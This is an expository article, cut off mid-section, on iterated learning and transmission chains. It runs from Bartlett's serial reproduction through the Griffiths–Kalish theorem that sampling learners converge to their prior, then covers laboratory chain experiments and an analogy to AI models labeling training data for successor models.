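# Iterated learning chains and the convergence of transmitted judgments to learners' priors

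## Chains of learners and chains of AI labelers

A transmission chain is a sequence of learners in which each one learns only from what the previous one produced. In the game of telephone, for example, players whisper a message down a line. Psychologists and linguists have long used such chains to study how stories, drawings and languages change as people pass them on. They have repeatedly found that the material drifts toward what the people in the chain already expected or found easy to learn. AI developers now build similar chains when they use one model to judge or label the training examples for another. Whether those chains drift in the same way depends on how closely a model trained on another model's labels resembles a person learning from another person.

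### Bartlett's retellings

Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, described the founding experiments in his 1932 book *Remembering*. In his method, serial reproduction, the first participant read a story or looked at a drawing and reproduced it from memory, and each later participant did the same with the previous participant's reproduction. In the chapter that introduces the method, *Experiments on Remembering* (1932, reissued 1995), Bartlett explained that he wanted to see the combined effect of changes made by many different people. He had in mind how a rumour or a decorative design passes from person to person until it reaches a "conventionalised" form, which can be so particular to one group that people use it to tell that group from others.

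Bartlett's best-known material was a Native American folk tale, *The War of the Ghosts*. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, quote his reasons for using folk stories: they pass quickly between groups, most participants find them interesting, and he could pick ones from a society very unlike the participants' own, with features he expected to change a good deal as they were passed on. He also ran some trials with more familiar material and found transformations there too.

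The stories got shorter and lost detail. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014) recount in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* that participants who reproduced drawings imposed their expectations on what they recalled, and that the pictures could turn into conventional depictions. The changes also tended to slow down. Bartlett wrote that "the final product approaches stability", which in a chain meant the stability of a social convention. Later theorists set out to derive both the drift toward expectations and the slowing of change.

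Some of the shortening was probably an artefact of the experiment. Bartlett himself thought that experimental conditions "very greatly favour abbreviation", and he conceded that writing a story out alone is very different from telling it to listeners. Ost and Costall add that he sometimes overstated his case, since his findings do not support the claim that memory always distorts. His theory rested on schemas, the organised past experience that a person brings to new material. It implies that a story that already fits the reader's schemas should survive more or less intact, while one that fits badly, but that the reader can still absorb, gets remade. Likewise, any chain that starts from what its learners already expect will hardly change, so its stability is not evidence that the learners lack a bias.

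Bartlett also used a method called repeated reproduction, which is easy to confuse with the chain. In repeated reproduction, the same person recalls the same story several times. In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger tested readers of *The War of the Ghosts* after 15 minutes, a week and six months. Because there is no second learner, this work is about individual memory and is only indirectly relevant to chains.

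### Kirby's model and the bottleneck

Linguists returned to chains around 2000, using simulated learners. Kirby's *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure* (2001) described a computer model in which artificial agents pass on a way of pairing meanings with signals. The model had no biological evolution or natural selection, and agents gained nothing by being understood. The agents started from an unstructured system, but their signals still evolved considerably. Kirby called this an iterated learning model. Iterated learning is learning from data produced by someone who learned in the same way, so the output of one individual's learning becomes the input to other individuals' learning (Smith, Kirby and Brighton, *Iterated Learning*).

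Much of the later work focused on the bottleneck, the limited amount of data that passes from one generation to the next. In each generation, a learner receives data, forms a hypothesis and produces data for the next learner. A language can express far more than any child hears, so each learner has to reconstruct it from a sample. Kirby and colleagues report that under this constraint, languages with an arbitrary signal for every meaning give way to compositional ones, in which the parts of an expression carry parts of its meaning.

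For example, suppose a language has labels for 27 pictures, made from three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion, and each learner has an even chance of hearing the label for any given picture. A label unique to one picture lasts only if every learner hears it, so its chance of lasting ten generations is 1 in 1,024. Suppose also that an ending marks the colour red on all nine red pictures, and that a learner needs to hear two of the nine to pick it up. Each learner has about a 98% chance of hearing at least two, so the ending has about an 82% chance of lasting ten generations. This calculation assumes that learners will generalise from two red pictures to all nine. That willingness is an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well.

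### Bayes' rule and Markov chains

Kirby's agents ran particular learning programs, so it was hard to tell how much of the outcome came from the program and how much from the chain. In 2007 Griffiths and Kalish replaced them with simpler learners that follow Bayes' rule.

Suppose a learner has to work out how its teacher judges pairs of answers, and considers two possibilities. Under the long rule the teacher prefers the longer answer in 80% of pairs. Under the short rule the teacher prefers the shorter one in 80% of pairs. These are the hypotheses. The learner begins by thinking the long rule twice as probable as the short one, so its prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, is 2/3 for long and 1/3 for short. Then a single piece of data comes in: the teacher picked the shorter answer. The likelihood is the probability of that data if a given hypothesis were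 true, here 0.2 under the long rule and 0.8 under the short rule. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The product is 2/3 × 0.2, or about 0.13, for the long rule and 1/3 × 0.8, or about 0.27, for the short rule. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives the posterior probabilities, 1/3 for the long rule and 2/3 for the short rule. One label reversed the odds, and five such labels in a row would have reduced the long rule's probability to about 0.2%. The prior matters a lot to a single learner with little data but hardly matters once the learner has plenty.

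The learner still must choose a rule before it can teach anyone. A sampling learner picks each hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior probability, so it would adopt the long rule one time in three. A maximising learner always picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, which here is the short rule.

The learner now becomes the teacher, judges one new pair and passes that single label to the next learner, who has the same prior. If the teacher follows the long rule, the label favours the longer answer with probability 0.8, and a sampling learner who sees that label adopts the long rule with probability 8/9. With probability 0.2 the label favours the shorter answer, and the learner adopts the long rule with probability 1/3. The long rule therefore passes on with probability 7/9. The same calculation shows that a teacher who follows the short rule produces a long-rule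 learner with probability 4/9. Earlier teachers affect the new learner only through the current teacher's rule, so the sequence of rules is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one.

If 2,700 of these chains all start with a teacher who follows the short rule, about 1,200 learners hold the long rule after one generation, about 1,600 after two, and about 1,733 after three. If they all start with the long rule instead, the number falls from 2,700 to 2,100, then 1,900, then about 1,833. Both series approach 1,800. Individual chains keep switching at that point, but in each generation about 400 leave the long rule and about 400 adopt it, so the total stays the same. This split of two thirds to one third is the stationary distribution, the distribution over hypotheses that one more generation leaves unchanged. By then the seed, the data or labels given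 to the first learner, no longer has any influence. Two thirds was also the learners' prior for the long rule, and this match is an instance of a general result that Griffiths and Kalish proved for sampling learners.

### From learners to AI labelers

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its abilities. They then train it on smaller sets of examples, many of which record a judgment, such as which of two answers is better, whether a comment is abusive, or what score an essay deserves. People used to supply most of these judgments. An AI labeler is a model whose judgments (labels, preferences, scores or reviews) developers use to train another model. A chain forms when model A labels a batch of examples, developers train model B on them, and B then labels a new batch for model C. The examples can come from any source, and C never sees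 the labels that A learned from.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, credit a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues with introducing reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace people's in steering the training. They report that almost every developer now uses some form of preference training. Earlier models contribute to this training either by writing the candidate responses or by ranking and selecting them.

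*Hunyuan-TurboS* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025) describes a panel of judge models built from Hunyuan-TurboS itself and intended to simulate human annotators. The judges compare pairs of responses and score them for accuracy, helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, conciseness and adherence to instructions, often with written reasons. The team combined the verdicts by a vote or a weighted score. It used the panel to compare the model with other Hunyuan models, find its weak points and choose what to train it on next, then evaluated the updated model again.

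Human experts in this loop help diagnose the weaknesses, write the high-quality answers used to correct them, and regularly check the judging procedure against their own evaluations. A separate reward model, used for reinforcement learning, was trained on about 200,000 comparisons labelled by people. *Hunyuan-TurboS* documents models doing annotators' work in a production system, but this would be a chain in the strict sense only if each round's judges came from the model that the previous round's judges had helped train, with no new human labels added between rounds.

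The terms carry over as follows.

| Term | In a chain of people | In a chain of AI labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A version of the story, or a grammar | A labeling rule, such as "prefer the longer answer" |
| Data | A retelling, or a set of utterances | Labeled examples |
| Prior | The expectations a participant arrives with | The pretraining prior: judgments the model is disposed to make before it learns from these labels |
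| Likelihood | How probable this retelling is, given a version of the story | How probable these labels are, given a rule |
| Posterior | What the participant believes after the retelling | How probable each rule is after training on the labels |
| Seed | The original story | The first set of labels, which may come from people |
| Bottleneck | What one person hears and remembers | The number of labeled examples that go forward |

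The prior is the hardest entry in the mapping to identify. A model does not store a list of labeling rules and their probabilities, and developers train it by adjusting its weights step by step, without applying Bayes' rule. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, use the same mapping to study model collapse, the loss of rare cases and variety in models trained repeatedly on model output. They call the mapping a structural correspondence and disclaim any formal mathematical equivalence.

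### Reset chains and continued chains

Every participant in Bartlett's experiments was a new person, but chains of models can be either reset or continued. In a reset chain, every generation starts from the same initial model, so only data pass from one generation to the next. In a continued chain, each generation starts from its predecessor's trained weights.

Guo and colleagues ran ten generations with two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers used some or all of them to train a fresh copy of the original base model. They chose this reset design because it separates the effects of the data from gradual drift in the weights and matches the theory's assumption that every learner begins with the same prior. Roe and colleagues ran both reset and continued chains. The continued chains imitate a company that keeps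 updating one model on fresh preference data, before or after release.

The theory fits a reset chain much better than a continued one. In a continued chain, the second model starts with whatever the first one learned, so the prior changes from one generation to the next and there is no single "learners' prior". In commercial practice, the distinction between the two chains can be less clear. A developer may pretrain an entirely new model for each release, which looks like a reset, but Roe and colleagues point out that text scraped from the internet increasingly contains the output of earlier models. The new model's prior therefore depends partly on its predecessors.

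Both teams also had their models write the text or responses that the next model learned from, rather than grade other people's work and pass on only the grades. A grade carries far less information than a page of prose, so these results apply to AI labelers only by analogy, and the effects could be stronger or weaker in chains of labelers.

Researchers hold three views about where a chain ends up. The first is that it converges to its learners' prior, so that after enough generations each judgment appears as often as the learners were initially disposed to make it. The second is that the chain exaggerates the prior, turning a mild leaning into a strong one. The third is that the end point also depends on other things, such as whether the learners differ from one another, whether they have to make themselves understood, or whether new data keep arriving from outside the chain.

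## The case that a chain ends at its learners' prior

The view that a chain ends at its learners' prior rests on a theorem about learners who follow Bayes' rule. Griffiths and Kalish gave a short proof in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (2005) and worked out the consequences in a longer paper, *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). If learners choose their hypotheses by sampling, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability as the chain gets longer. Neither the seed nor the size of the bottleneck affects this end point. The bottleneck result is more surprising, because Kirby had used the bottleneck to explain why structured languages emerge at all.

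### The assumptions

The proof needs five assumptions:

1. All learners consider the same hypotheses, start with the same prior and produce data in the same way.
2. Each learner sees only the data that the previous learner produced.
3. Learners know how teachers produce data. If a teacher who follows a rule mislabels one example in ten, the learner's likelihoods allow for exactly that error rate.
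4. Each learner samples from its posterior.
5. The chain is ergodic. This means that it can get from any hypothesis to any other in some number of generations, and that it does not cycle through them in a fixed rhythm.

Griffiths and Kalish extended the result from a single line of learners to a very large population in which each learner learns from a randomly chosen member. The share of people who hold a hypothesis then converges to its prior probability, provided that no hypothesis gives its holders an advantage in passing it on. Some languages may be more useful than others for communicating, however, and Griffiths and Kalish conceded in 2005 that this condition is probably false for language.

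Learners do not have to calculate with Bayes' rule either. Griffiths and Kalish used the rule to describe the problem a learner solves, and left open how a mind or a neural network solves it. They also warned against treating the prior as innate. It includes everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to adopt, including memory limits, general learning habits and evidence from other domains. They suggested thinking of it as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting the hypothesis. Suppose two rules disagree about every example and teachers err one time in ten, so each label favours one rule over the other by nine to one. A learner who starts out favouring rule A by seven to three will lean toward rule B after one label in B's favour, while a learner who starts out favouring A by nineteen to one will need two.

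Sampling is probably the assumption most open to dispute. Griffiths and Kalish supported it by citing probability matching, a common finding in experiments on human learning. People often choose each answer about as often as it has been right, although they would score better by always choosing the most likely one. Griffiths and Kalish acknowledged that researchers had not studied this in much depth for language learning. If learners instead maximise, always choosing the most probable hypothesis, the chain has a different end point.

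### The proof

Write h for the teacher's hypothesis, h′ for the next learner's hypothesis and d for the data that pass between them. The symbol Σ means "add up over all possible values". A teacher who holds h produces d with probability P(d | h), and a learner who sees d adopts h′ with probability P(h′ | d). The probability of moving from h to h′ in one generation is therefore

P(h′ | h) = Σ_d P(h′ | d) × P(d | h)

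Suppose the teacher's hypothesis is a random draw from the prior, so that the teacher holds h with probability P(h). The proof shows that the learner's hypothesis is then also a random draw from the prior.

Step 1. Average the transition probability over all the hypotheses the teacher might hold:

P(learner holds h′) = Σ_h Σ_d P(h′ | d) × P(d | h) × P(h)

Step 2. The learner responds only to the data, so P(h′ | d) is the same whatever the teacher believed. The sum over teachers can move inside:

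= Σ_d P(h′ | d) × [ Σ_h P(d | h) × P(h) ]

Step 3. The bracket is the overall probability of the data when the teacher's hypothesis comes from the prior. Call it P(d):

= Σ_d P(h′ | d) × P(d)

Step 4. Use Bayes' rule to write out the posterior:

= Σ_d [ P(d | h′) × P(h′) / P(d) ] × P(d)

Step 5. P(d) cancels, and P(h′) does not depend on the data, so it can move to the front:

= P(h′) × Σ_d P(d | h′)

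Step 6. A teacher who holds h′ is certain to produce some data or other, so the remaining sum equals 1:

= P(h′)

The cancellation at step 5 depends on most of the assumptions. One of the two P(d) terms is how often the data actually occur in the chain, and the other, in the denominator of Bayes' rule, is how often the learner expected them to occur. They are equal only because teacher and learner share a prior and the learner knows how teachers produce data. Step 4 depends on sampling, since only a sampling learner adopts h′ with exactly its posterior probability.

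So far this proves only that the prior is a stationary distribution. To show that chains converge to it, Griffiths and Kalish used the standard result that an ergodic Markov chain with a finite number of states has only one stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting point. They stated the theorem for finite sets of hypotheses and noted that similar results hold for continuous ones, with longer proofs.

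Their informal explanation is that the seed enters the chain only once, while learners apply the prior at every generation. A first learner with unusual data may pass an unusual hypothesis to the next few learners. But each of them weighs its data against the same prior, and the prior is the only distribution that this repeated weighing leaves unchanged.

The data also settle into a long-run distribution. If hypotheses appear with their prior probabilities, a given set of data d appears with probability P(d) = Σ_h P(d | h) × P(h). This is the prior predictive distribution, the distribution of data from someone who draws a hypothesis from the prior and then speaks or labels according to it. Observers usually see only the data, so this is the form of the theorem they can check directly.

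The proof also covers learners who never commit to a single hypothesis. Such a learner averages the predictions of every hypothesis, weighting each by its posterior probability. Its output has the same probabilities as that of a learner who samples one hypothesis and then follows it, so the data converge to the same distribution. When a learner passes on more than one label, a sampling learner uses one hypothesis for the whole batch, so its labels tend to agree with each other. An averaging learner has to reproduce that agreement. If it drew each label separately from its averaged prediction, it would not produce data in the way the next learner assumes, and the proof would not apply.

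### The link to Gibbs sampling

Griffiths and Kalish noticed that a chain of sampling learners carries out the same steps as Gibbs sampling, an algorithm statisticians already used. Gibbs sampling draws random samples from a distribution over several quantities when sampling from it directly is too hard. It starts with arbitrary values, redraws the first quantity given the current values of the others, then does the same for each remaining quantity, and repeats the cycle. After enough rounds, the values behave like draws from the intended distribution.

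A transmission chain of learners who sample their hypotheses is equivalent to a Gibbs sampler whose two variables are the hypothesis and the data, and whose target distribution is P(d | h) × P(h). Each learner draws a hypothesis given the data, then, as a teacher, draws new data given that hypothesis. Results about Gibbs samplers therefore apply to these chains too. For instance, the distance from the target distribution generally shrinks by a roughly constant factor in each generation.

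If a long chain produces samples from its learners' prior, an experimenter can run one to find out what that prior is, as Griffiths and Kalish proposed in 2005. Psychologists later did this in the laboratory.

### Two labeling rules

Suppose two labeling rules, A and B, disagree about every example. The learners' prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. A teacher labels one example, following its own rule with probability 0.9, and the next learner sees that one label.

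Bayes' rule gives A a posterior of 0.955 if the label fits rule A, and 0.206 if it fits rule B.

A teacher who follows B gives an A label one time in ten and a B label nine times in ten, so the learner adopts A with probability 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 = 0.281. If the teacher follows A, the learner adopts B with probability 0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.794 = 0.120.

For two hypotheses, the long-run probability of A is the rate of switching into A divided by the sum of the rates of switching into and out of A. Here that is 0.281 / (0.281 + 0.120) = 0.70, which equals the prior, as the theorem predicts.

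The second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities determines how fast the chain converges. For two hypotheses, it is 1 minus the sum of the two switching rates, here 1 − 0.281 − 0.120 = 0.599. In each generation, the gap between the current probability of A and its long-run value of 0.7 is multiplied by 0.599. If the chain starts at B, the probability of A after n generations is 0.7 × (1 − 0.599ⁿ).

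| Generations | Probability of A after a start at B | Probability of A after a start at A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

After ten generations the two starting points are almost indistinguishable.

The same example illustrates how much the third assumption matters. Suppose the learners still believe that teachers err one time in ten, but the true rate is three in ten. The chain then ends with A at 61%. If the teachers never err, it ends with A at 82%. A modest mistake about how reliable teachers are can therefore move the end point well away from the prior of 0.7, in either direction.

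### Why a chain does not settle on one answer

People often summarise the theorem by saying that a chain "converges to the prior". This means that the probability of finding a chain at a given rule converges to that rule's prior probability, as does the share of many parallel chains at that rule. An individual chain keeps switching, as it did between the long and short rules, and does not settle permanently on the rule its learners find most plausible. In the example, spells at rule A last 8.3 generations on average and spells at rule B last 3.6, so the chain is at A 70% of the time, matching the prior. Griffiths and Kalish compared language change after convergence to a random walk through the prior.

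*Model 16*, a worked simulation from an online tutorial, shows this convergence. The learners hear ten sentences, some with the subject first and some with the verb first, and have to infer how often the language uses each order. They sample an estimate from their posterior and then produce ten sentences of their own. With a flat prior, which makes every mixture equally likely, one chain that started from five subject-first sentences produced 8, 9, 5, 7, 3, 2, 7, 2, 5 and 0 in its first ten generations. That chain showed no sign of settling, but across 10,000 such chains the distribution of results matched the flat prior by the twentieth generation.

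The tutorial repeated this with two other priors, one favouring regular languages, in which speakers nearly always use the same order, and one favouring an even mixture. The average was about five subject-first sentences out of ten in all three cases, but the distributions differed greatly. Under the prior for regularity, most chains ended with either none or all ten. This matches the theorem, which predicts about 38% of chains at each extreme. A single chain under this prior can stay at one extreme for many generations and appear to have settled there permanently, so recovering the prior requires running many chains or following one for a very long time.

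Each learner in a chain also resembles the one before, so a chain gives less information about the prior than the same number of independent draws. In the two-rule example, 100 successive learners give about as much information as 25 independent draws.

This may partly explain why Bartlett's retellings approached stability. On the sampling account, a story that its readers find very improbable will change quickly at first, then more slowly once it reaches a form they find probable. It never becomes strictly stable, so in a long enough chain it should eventually change again.

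### What sets the speed

Passing more information between generations greatly slows the chain's convergence but does not change its end point. If the teacher in the two-rule example passes on two labels, the learner is less likely to mistake the teacher's rule. The probability of switching from B to A falls to 0.159, the second eigenvalue rises to 0.773, and the chain takes about twice as long to approach 0.7. Longer batches of labels slow it much more.

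| Labels passed on | Probability of switching from B to A | Second eigenvalue | Generations needed to halve the gap | Long-run probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.281 | 0.599 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0.773 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.965 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | about 320 | 0.7 |

AI training usually involves far more than ten labels. If every label were an independent and equally informative sign of the teacher's rule, a chain of models that passed on thousands of them would keep its first rule for longer than any developer could run the chain. The theorem would still be true of that chain, but it would be of no practical use in predicting what the chain does. Real labels will often be less informative, because some concern examples on which the competing rules agree and some repeat the same error.

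The chain converges faster when the data are less informative. With one label, lowering the error rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the eigenvalue from 0.599 to 0.953, and the gap then takes about 14 generations to halve. With an error rate of one half, the labels are pure noise, so each learner draws from its prior and the chain converges in one generation. Overlap between the rules also speeds convergence. If there is an even chance that the one example is a case on which A and B agree, the eigenvalue at the original error rate drops from 0.599 to 0.299, because half of the learners see a label that cannot help them choose between the rules.

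How fast a chain converges also depends on its starting point and the shape of the prior. The tutorial's chains with a prior for regularity converged within twenty generations partly because they started with five subject-first sentences out of ten, which is already the long-run average. In that model, each generation keeps 98% of any difference between the expected count and the long-run average. A chain that started with all ten sentences subject-first would still average more than eight after twenty generations, because learners who strongly expect a regular language are slow to give up whichever one they first hear.

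Griffiths and Kalish checked the role of the bottleneck in a simulation closer to Kirby's. Their languages paired four meanings with four signals. Four languages were compositional, and the other 256 were arbitrary pairings. One version of the prior gave the compositional languages half the total probability, which made each of them 64 times as probable as any arbitrary one. Over 10,000 generations the languages appeared about as often as the prior predicted, whether learners heard one, three or ten utterances, although with ten the same language could dominate for hundreds of generations. When the researchers cut the compositional languages' share of the prior to 1%, these languages became rare.

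A tight bottleneck gave compositional languages a bigger advantage in surviving from one generation to the next, much as Kirby's group had found, at least when each compositional language had a higher prior than any arbitrary one. But the bottleneck did not affect how common compositional languages were in the long run. On this account, transmission only brings out what learners already favour, so the learners' bias is what needs explaining. Griffiths and Kalish suggested that the programs in the earlier simulations had favoured compositional languages from the start, even though no one had written that preference down as a prior.

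They themselves gave reasons to be cautious about that suggestion. Most of those programs have no clean Bayesian interpretation, and many of the simulations ran until the language stopped changing, which should not happen in an ergodic chain. The theorem may therefore not apply to them. In 2007 Griffiths and Kalish added that many of the programs behaved more like maximising learners, for which the size of the bottleneck does affect the end point.

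### How the time grows with the number of choices

The example above has only two rules, but a real language or labeling policy involves many separate choices. In *Convergence Bounds for Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein (2009) asked how the time to convergence grows with the number of choices. They wanted to know whether features that many languages share reflect constraints on learning or descent from a common ancestor. If chains quickly lose the influence of their starting point, common descent becomes a weaker explanation.

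In one model from Rafferty and colleagues, a language consists of n settings, each on or off. The learner sees all but m of the settings, with the hidden ones chosen at random, and fills in the missing ones from its prior. They assumed a uniform prior, under which every combination of settings is equally probable. They counted a chain as converged once the total variation distance between its current distribution and the prior fell below a small threshold. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of hypotheses.

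When one setting is missing in each generation, the number of generations needed is at most of the order of n log n, where n is the number of settings. Each generation resets one randomly chosen setting by a coin flip, and once every setting has been reset, nothing of the first language remains. This is the same problem as collecting a full set of n coupons from cereal boxes. The last few coupons take the longest, because by then most boxes contain one the collector already has. The expected number of generations is n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is about 29 for ten settings and 72 for twenty.

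This is quick, given that the number of possible languages grows from 1,024 to more than a million between those two cases. A chain can stop depending on its starting language without visiting every language. If m settings are missing in each generation, the bound becomes (n/m) log n. Rafferty and colleagues obtained the same order of growth for a second model, in which learners rank n constraints. Each generation in that model is like taking one card out of a deck and putting it back at a random place.

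These bounds assume that every setting is equally likely to go missing and that learners have no preference about how to fill it in. A later paper, *Analyzing the rate at which languages lose the influence of a common ancestor* (2014), relaxed some of these assumptions and found that chains generally took longer to converge as the model became more realistic. So n log n is a safer estimate of convergence time for an idealised chain than for a real one.

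### When a chain never leaves a hypothesis

This convergence requires that learners sometimes adopt a different rule from their teacher's. Suppose the error rate in the two-rule example is zero. A teacher who follows B then always gives B's label, and the learner rules out A, however much its prior favoured A. Both switching probabilities are zero and the second eigenvalue is 1, so the gap never shrinks and every later learner holds the rule the first one adopted.

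The six steps of the proof still hold in this case. If 70% of teachers start with rule A, 70% of learners will have it in every later generation, and the same is true of 10% or 95%. Every distribution is stationary, so knowing that the prior is stationary doesn't help predict where a chain will go.

Griffiths and Kalish call a hypothesis that a chain can enter but not leave a sink. In the two-rule case, either some error in the labels or some overlap between the rules is enough to remove the sinks. A chain can also get stuck in a group of hypotheses. Suppose three rules have priors of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and learners sometimes confuse the first two with each other but never with the third. A chain that starts in the first pair stays there, and its probabilities of holding each rule converge to those rules' priors rescaled to add up to one, about 0.71 and 0.29. The chain therefore converges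 to the prior only within the group that its seed leads to.

The other way a chain can fail to be ergodic is by alternating forever, with each generation adopting the opposite rule from its teacher. A chain of sampling learners who meet the other assumptions cannot do this. Any data a teacher produces are possible under the teacher's own hypothesis, so the learner always has some chance of adopting that hypothesis instead of the opposite one.

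In practice, a chain that almost never moves is as much of a problem as one that never moves. With an error rate of one in a thousand and one label per generation, a learner whose teacher follows B adopts A about one time in 300. Such a chain is ergodic and will spend 70% of its time at A in the long run. But in a ten-generation experiment starting at B, about 97% of the chains would never leave B. The results would look just like those of chains that cannot leave B, or of learners whose prior overwhelmingly favoured B.

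## Experiments with human chains

Bartlett's retellings could not test the theorem, because nobody had worked out beforehand what his participants expected of a folk tale. A proper test needs a task for which researchers already have some idea of people's prior, and chains that start far from it. Psychologists began running such experiments in the mid-2000s. In most of their chains, the influence of the seed faded within a few generations. Showing that the chains ended at the learners' prior is harder, because that requires estimating the prior without using the chains.

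### Learning a function

In 2007 Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky taught 288 psychology students a relation between the width of one bar and the height of another. A student saw a horizontal bar, used a slider to set the height of a vertical bar, and then saw the correct height. After 50 of these trials, the student set heights for 50 widths, half of them new, without feedback. Those 50 answers became the next student's training data. The students formed 32 chains of nine generations and did not know that their answers would be used to teach others.

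Eight chains started from each of four relations: a rising straight line, a falling straight line, a U-shaped curve and a random pairing of widths with heights. Earlier research had found that people tend to assume a rising line at first and need the least training to learn one. By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had arrived at a rising line, including 20 of the 24 that had started from a different relation. Of the other four, three ended with a falling line, which two of them had started with, and one never settled.

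Two years later, *The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) overstated the result by saying that all the chains had reliably converged to rising lines. The theorem does not require all the chains to agree. If the prior gives falling lines a little probability, a few chains should produce them at any given time. Falling lines also appeared in three chains that had started from the random pairing or the U-shape. The experimenters took this as a sign of such a mixed prior, but said they would need much more data to confirm that the chains had converged and to map the distribution in detail.

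The prior in this experiment came from separate research, but only as a rough ranking with rising lines at the top. The ranking included no probabilities, so nobody could say whether 28 out of 32 was the right number.

It is also unclear what the ranking measures. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* distinguishes two reasons why a pattern might spread along a chain: people may find it easier to memorise, or they may guess it when they remember nothing. A rising line could prevail for either reason. Griffiths and Kalish count both as part of the prior, since they include memory limits in it. But a change in the task would probably affect the two differently. Longer training, for example, should reduce guessing.

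### Learning a category

In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) replaced the chain of people with a single person, whose answer on each trial determined the examples on the next. The mathematics is the same, and the assumption that all learners share a prior is easier to defend because one person takes the place of every learner in the chain.

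The participants saw drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small, giving eight possible amoebae. On each trial they saw two members of a "species" and chose the species from the 15 possible sets of four amoebae that contained both. The computer then drew two members at random from the chosen species and showed them on the next trial of that chain. Each participant worked through six chains of ten iterations, mixed with other trials whose examples did not depend on earlier answers.

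The six chains started from six types of category that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared in 1961. One feature, such as colour, decides membership in Type I, and two features decide it in Type II. Types III, IV and V each follow a one-feature rule with an exception. In Type VI, no two members share more than one feature. Participants in the 1961 study found Type I the easiest to learn, then Type II, then the three types with exceptions, and Type VI the hardest.

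The 15 candidate species that contain both examples fit them equally well, so Bayes' rule only rescales their prior probabilities. The researchers could therefore estimate the prior from participants' individual choices. Dividing each type's share of the choices by the number of categories of that type gives the prior for a single category.

| Type | Categories of this type | Prior for the whole type | Prior for one category |
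|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6 | 0.687 | 0.115 |
| II | 6 | 0.136 | 0.023 |
| III | 24 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| IV | 8 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| V | 24 | 0.079 | 0.003 |
| VI | 2 | 0.039 | 0.020 |

Type I soon dominated, whatever type a chain started from. Across all chains, the correlation between the predicted and observed share of each type at each iteration was 0.997. In a second experiment, participants saw three members of the species, which left only five candidates. These chains moved more slowly, as the theory predicts, and had not fully converged after ten iterations.

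The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers estimated the prior partly from choices made inside the chains. It does show that one fixed set of preferences, applied at every step, reproduces the whole course of the chains. This might not have happened if, for instance, people had changed their preferences as they went along. The researchers also excluded 48 of the 117 participants in the first experiment, because a statistical procedure that compared people's answers with random choices and with the Bayesian model classed these participants as probably answering at random. Excluding them may have improved the model's fit.

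The 1961 ranking is a more independent check, and it agrees with the estimates except on Type VI. The earlier participants found Type VI categories the hardest to learn, but in the new experiment a single Type VI category was nearly as probable as a Type II category and at least about six times as probable as any category of Types III to V. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this is because their participants could see the examples and all the options on the screen, while the earlier participants had to memorise examples. Type VI categories are also very symmetrical, which is easier to notice when they are shown side by side. If this explanation is right, a prior depends on the task as well as the person, so an independent measurement from another task may be of a different prior.

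Researchers have not settled whether a chain of one person can substitute for a chain of many. *Using Category Structures to Test Iterated Learning as a Method for Identifying Inductive Biases* (2008) presents the method as suitable for both designs, with answers going either back to the same participant or on to another. *The evolution of category systems within and between learners* argues that the two should give different results because people vary in their beliefs, which should lead a chain of different people to explore a narrower range of hypotheses and end with simpler ones. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* cites an experiment in which the two designs revealed largely the same biases, although the paper's own participants made errors more like their own earlier ones than like other people's.

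### Word frequencies and coin flips

Languages tend to lose unpredictable variation. If speakers use two words interchangeably, one often takes over. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, asked whether a bias too weak to notice in a single learner could cause this.

Participants learned made-up names for six moving objects. Each object appeared ten times, always with one of two names. The split between the names ranged from 10–0 for one object to 5–5 for another. Participants then chose between the two names ten times for each object. In a first experiment with 30 people and no chain, they roughly reproduced the proportions they had heard. On average, they chose a name 3.6 times if they had heard it three times, and five times if they had heard it five times.

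The second experiment used the same task with 50 people in ten chains of five. Every participant learned words for six objects, so the chains had 60 competing pairs of words in total. By the fourth generation, each participant used a single word for each object.

To describe the bias, Reali and Griffiths used a Beta distribution, a standard family of priors for an unknown proportion. Write θ for the share of one of the two words. The prior density of θ is proportional to

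θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(a − 1)

When a is 1, all shares are equally probable under the prior. Larger values of a make even mixtures more probable, and smaller values make shares close to 0 or 1 more probable. If a learner hears the word x times out of N, the mean of the posterior is (x + a) / (N + 2a), so the prior has the same weight as 2a extra observations.

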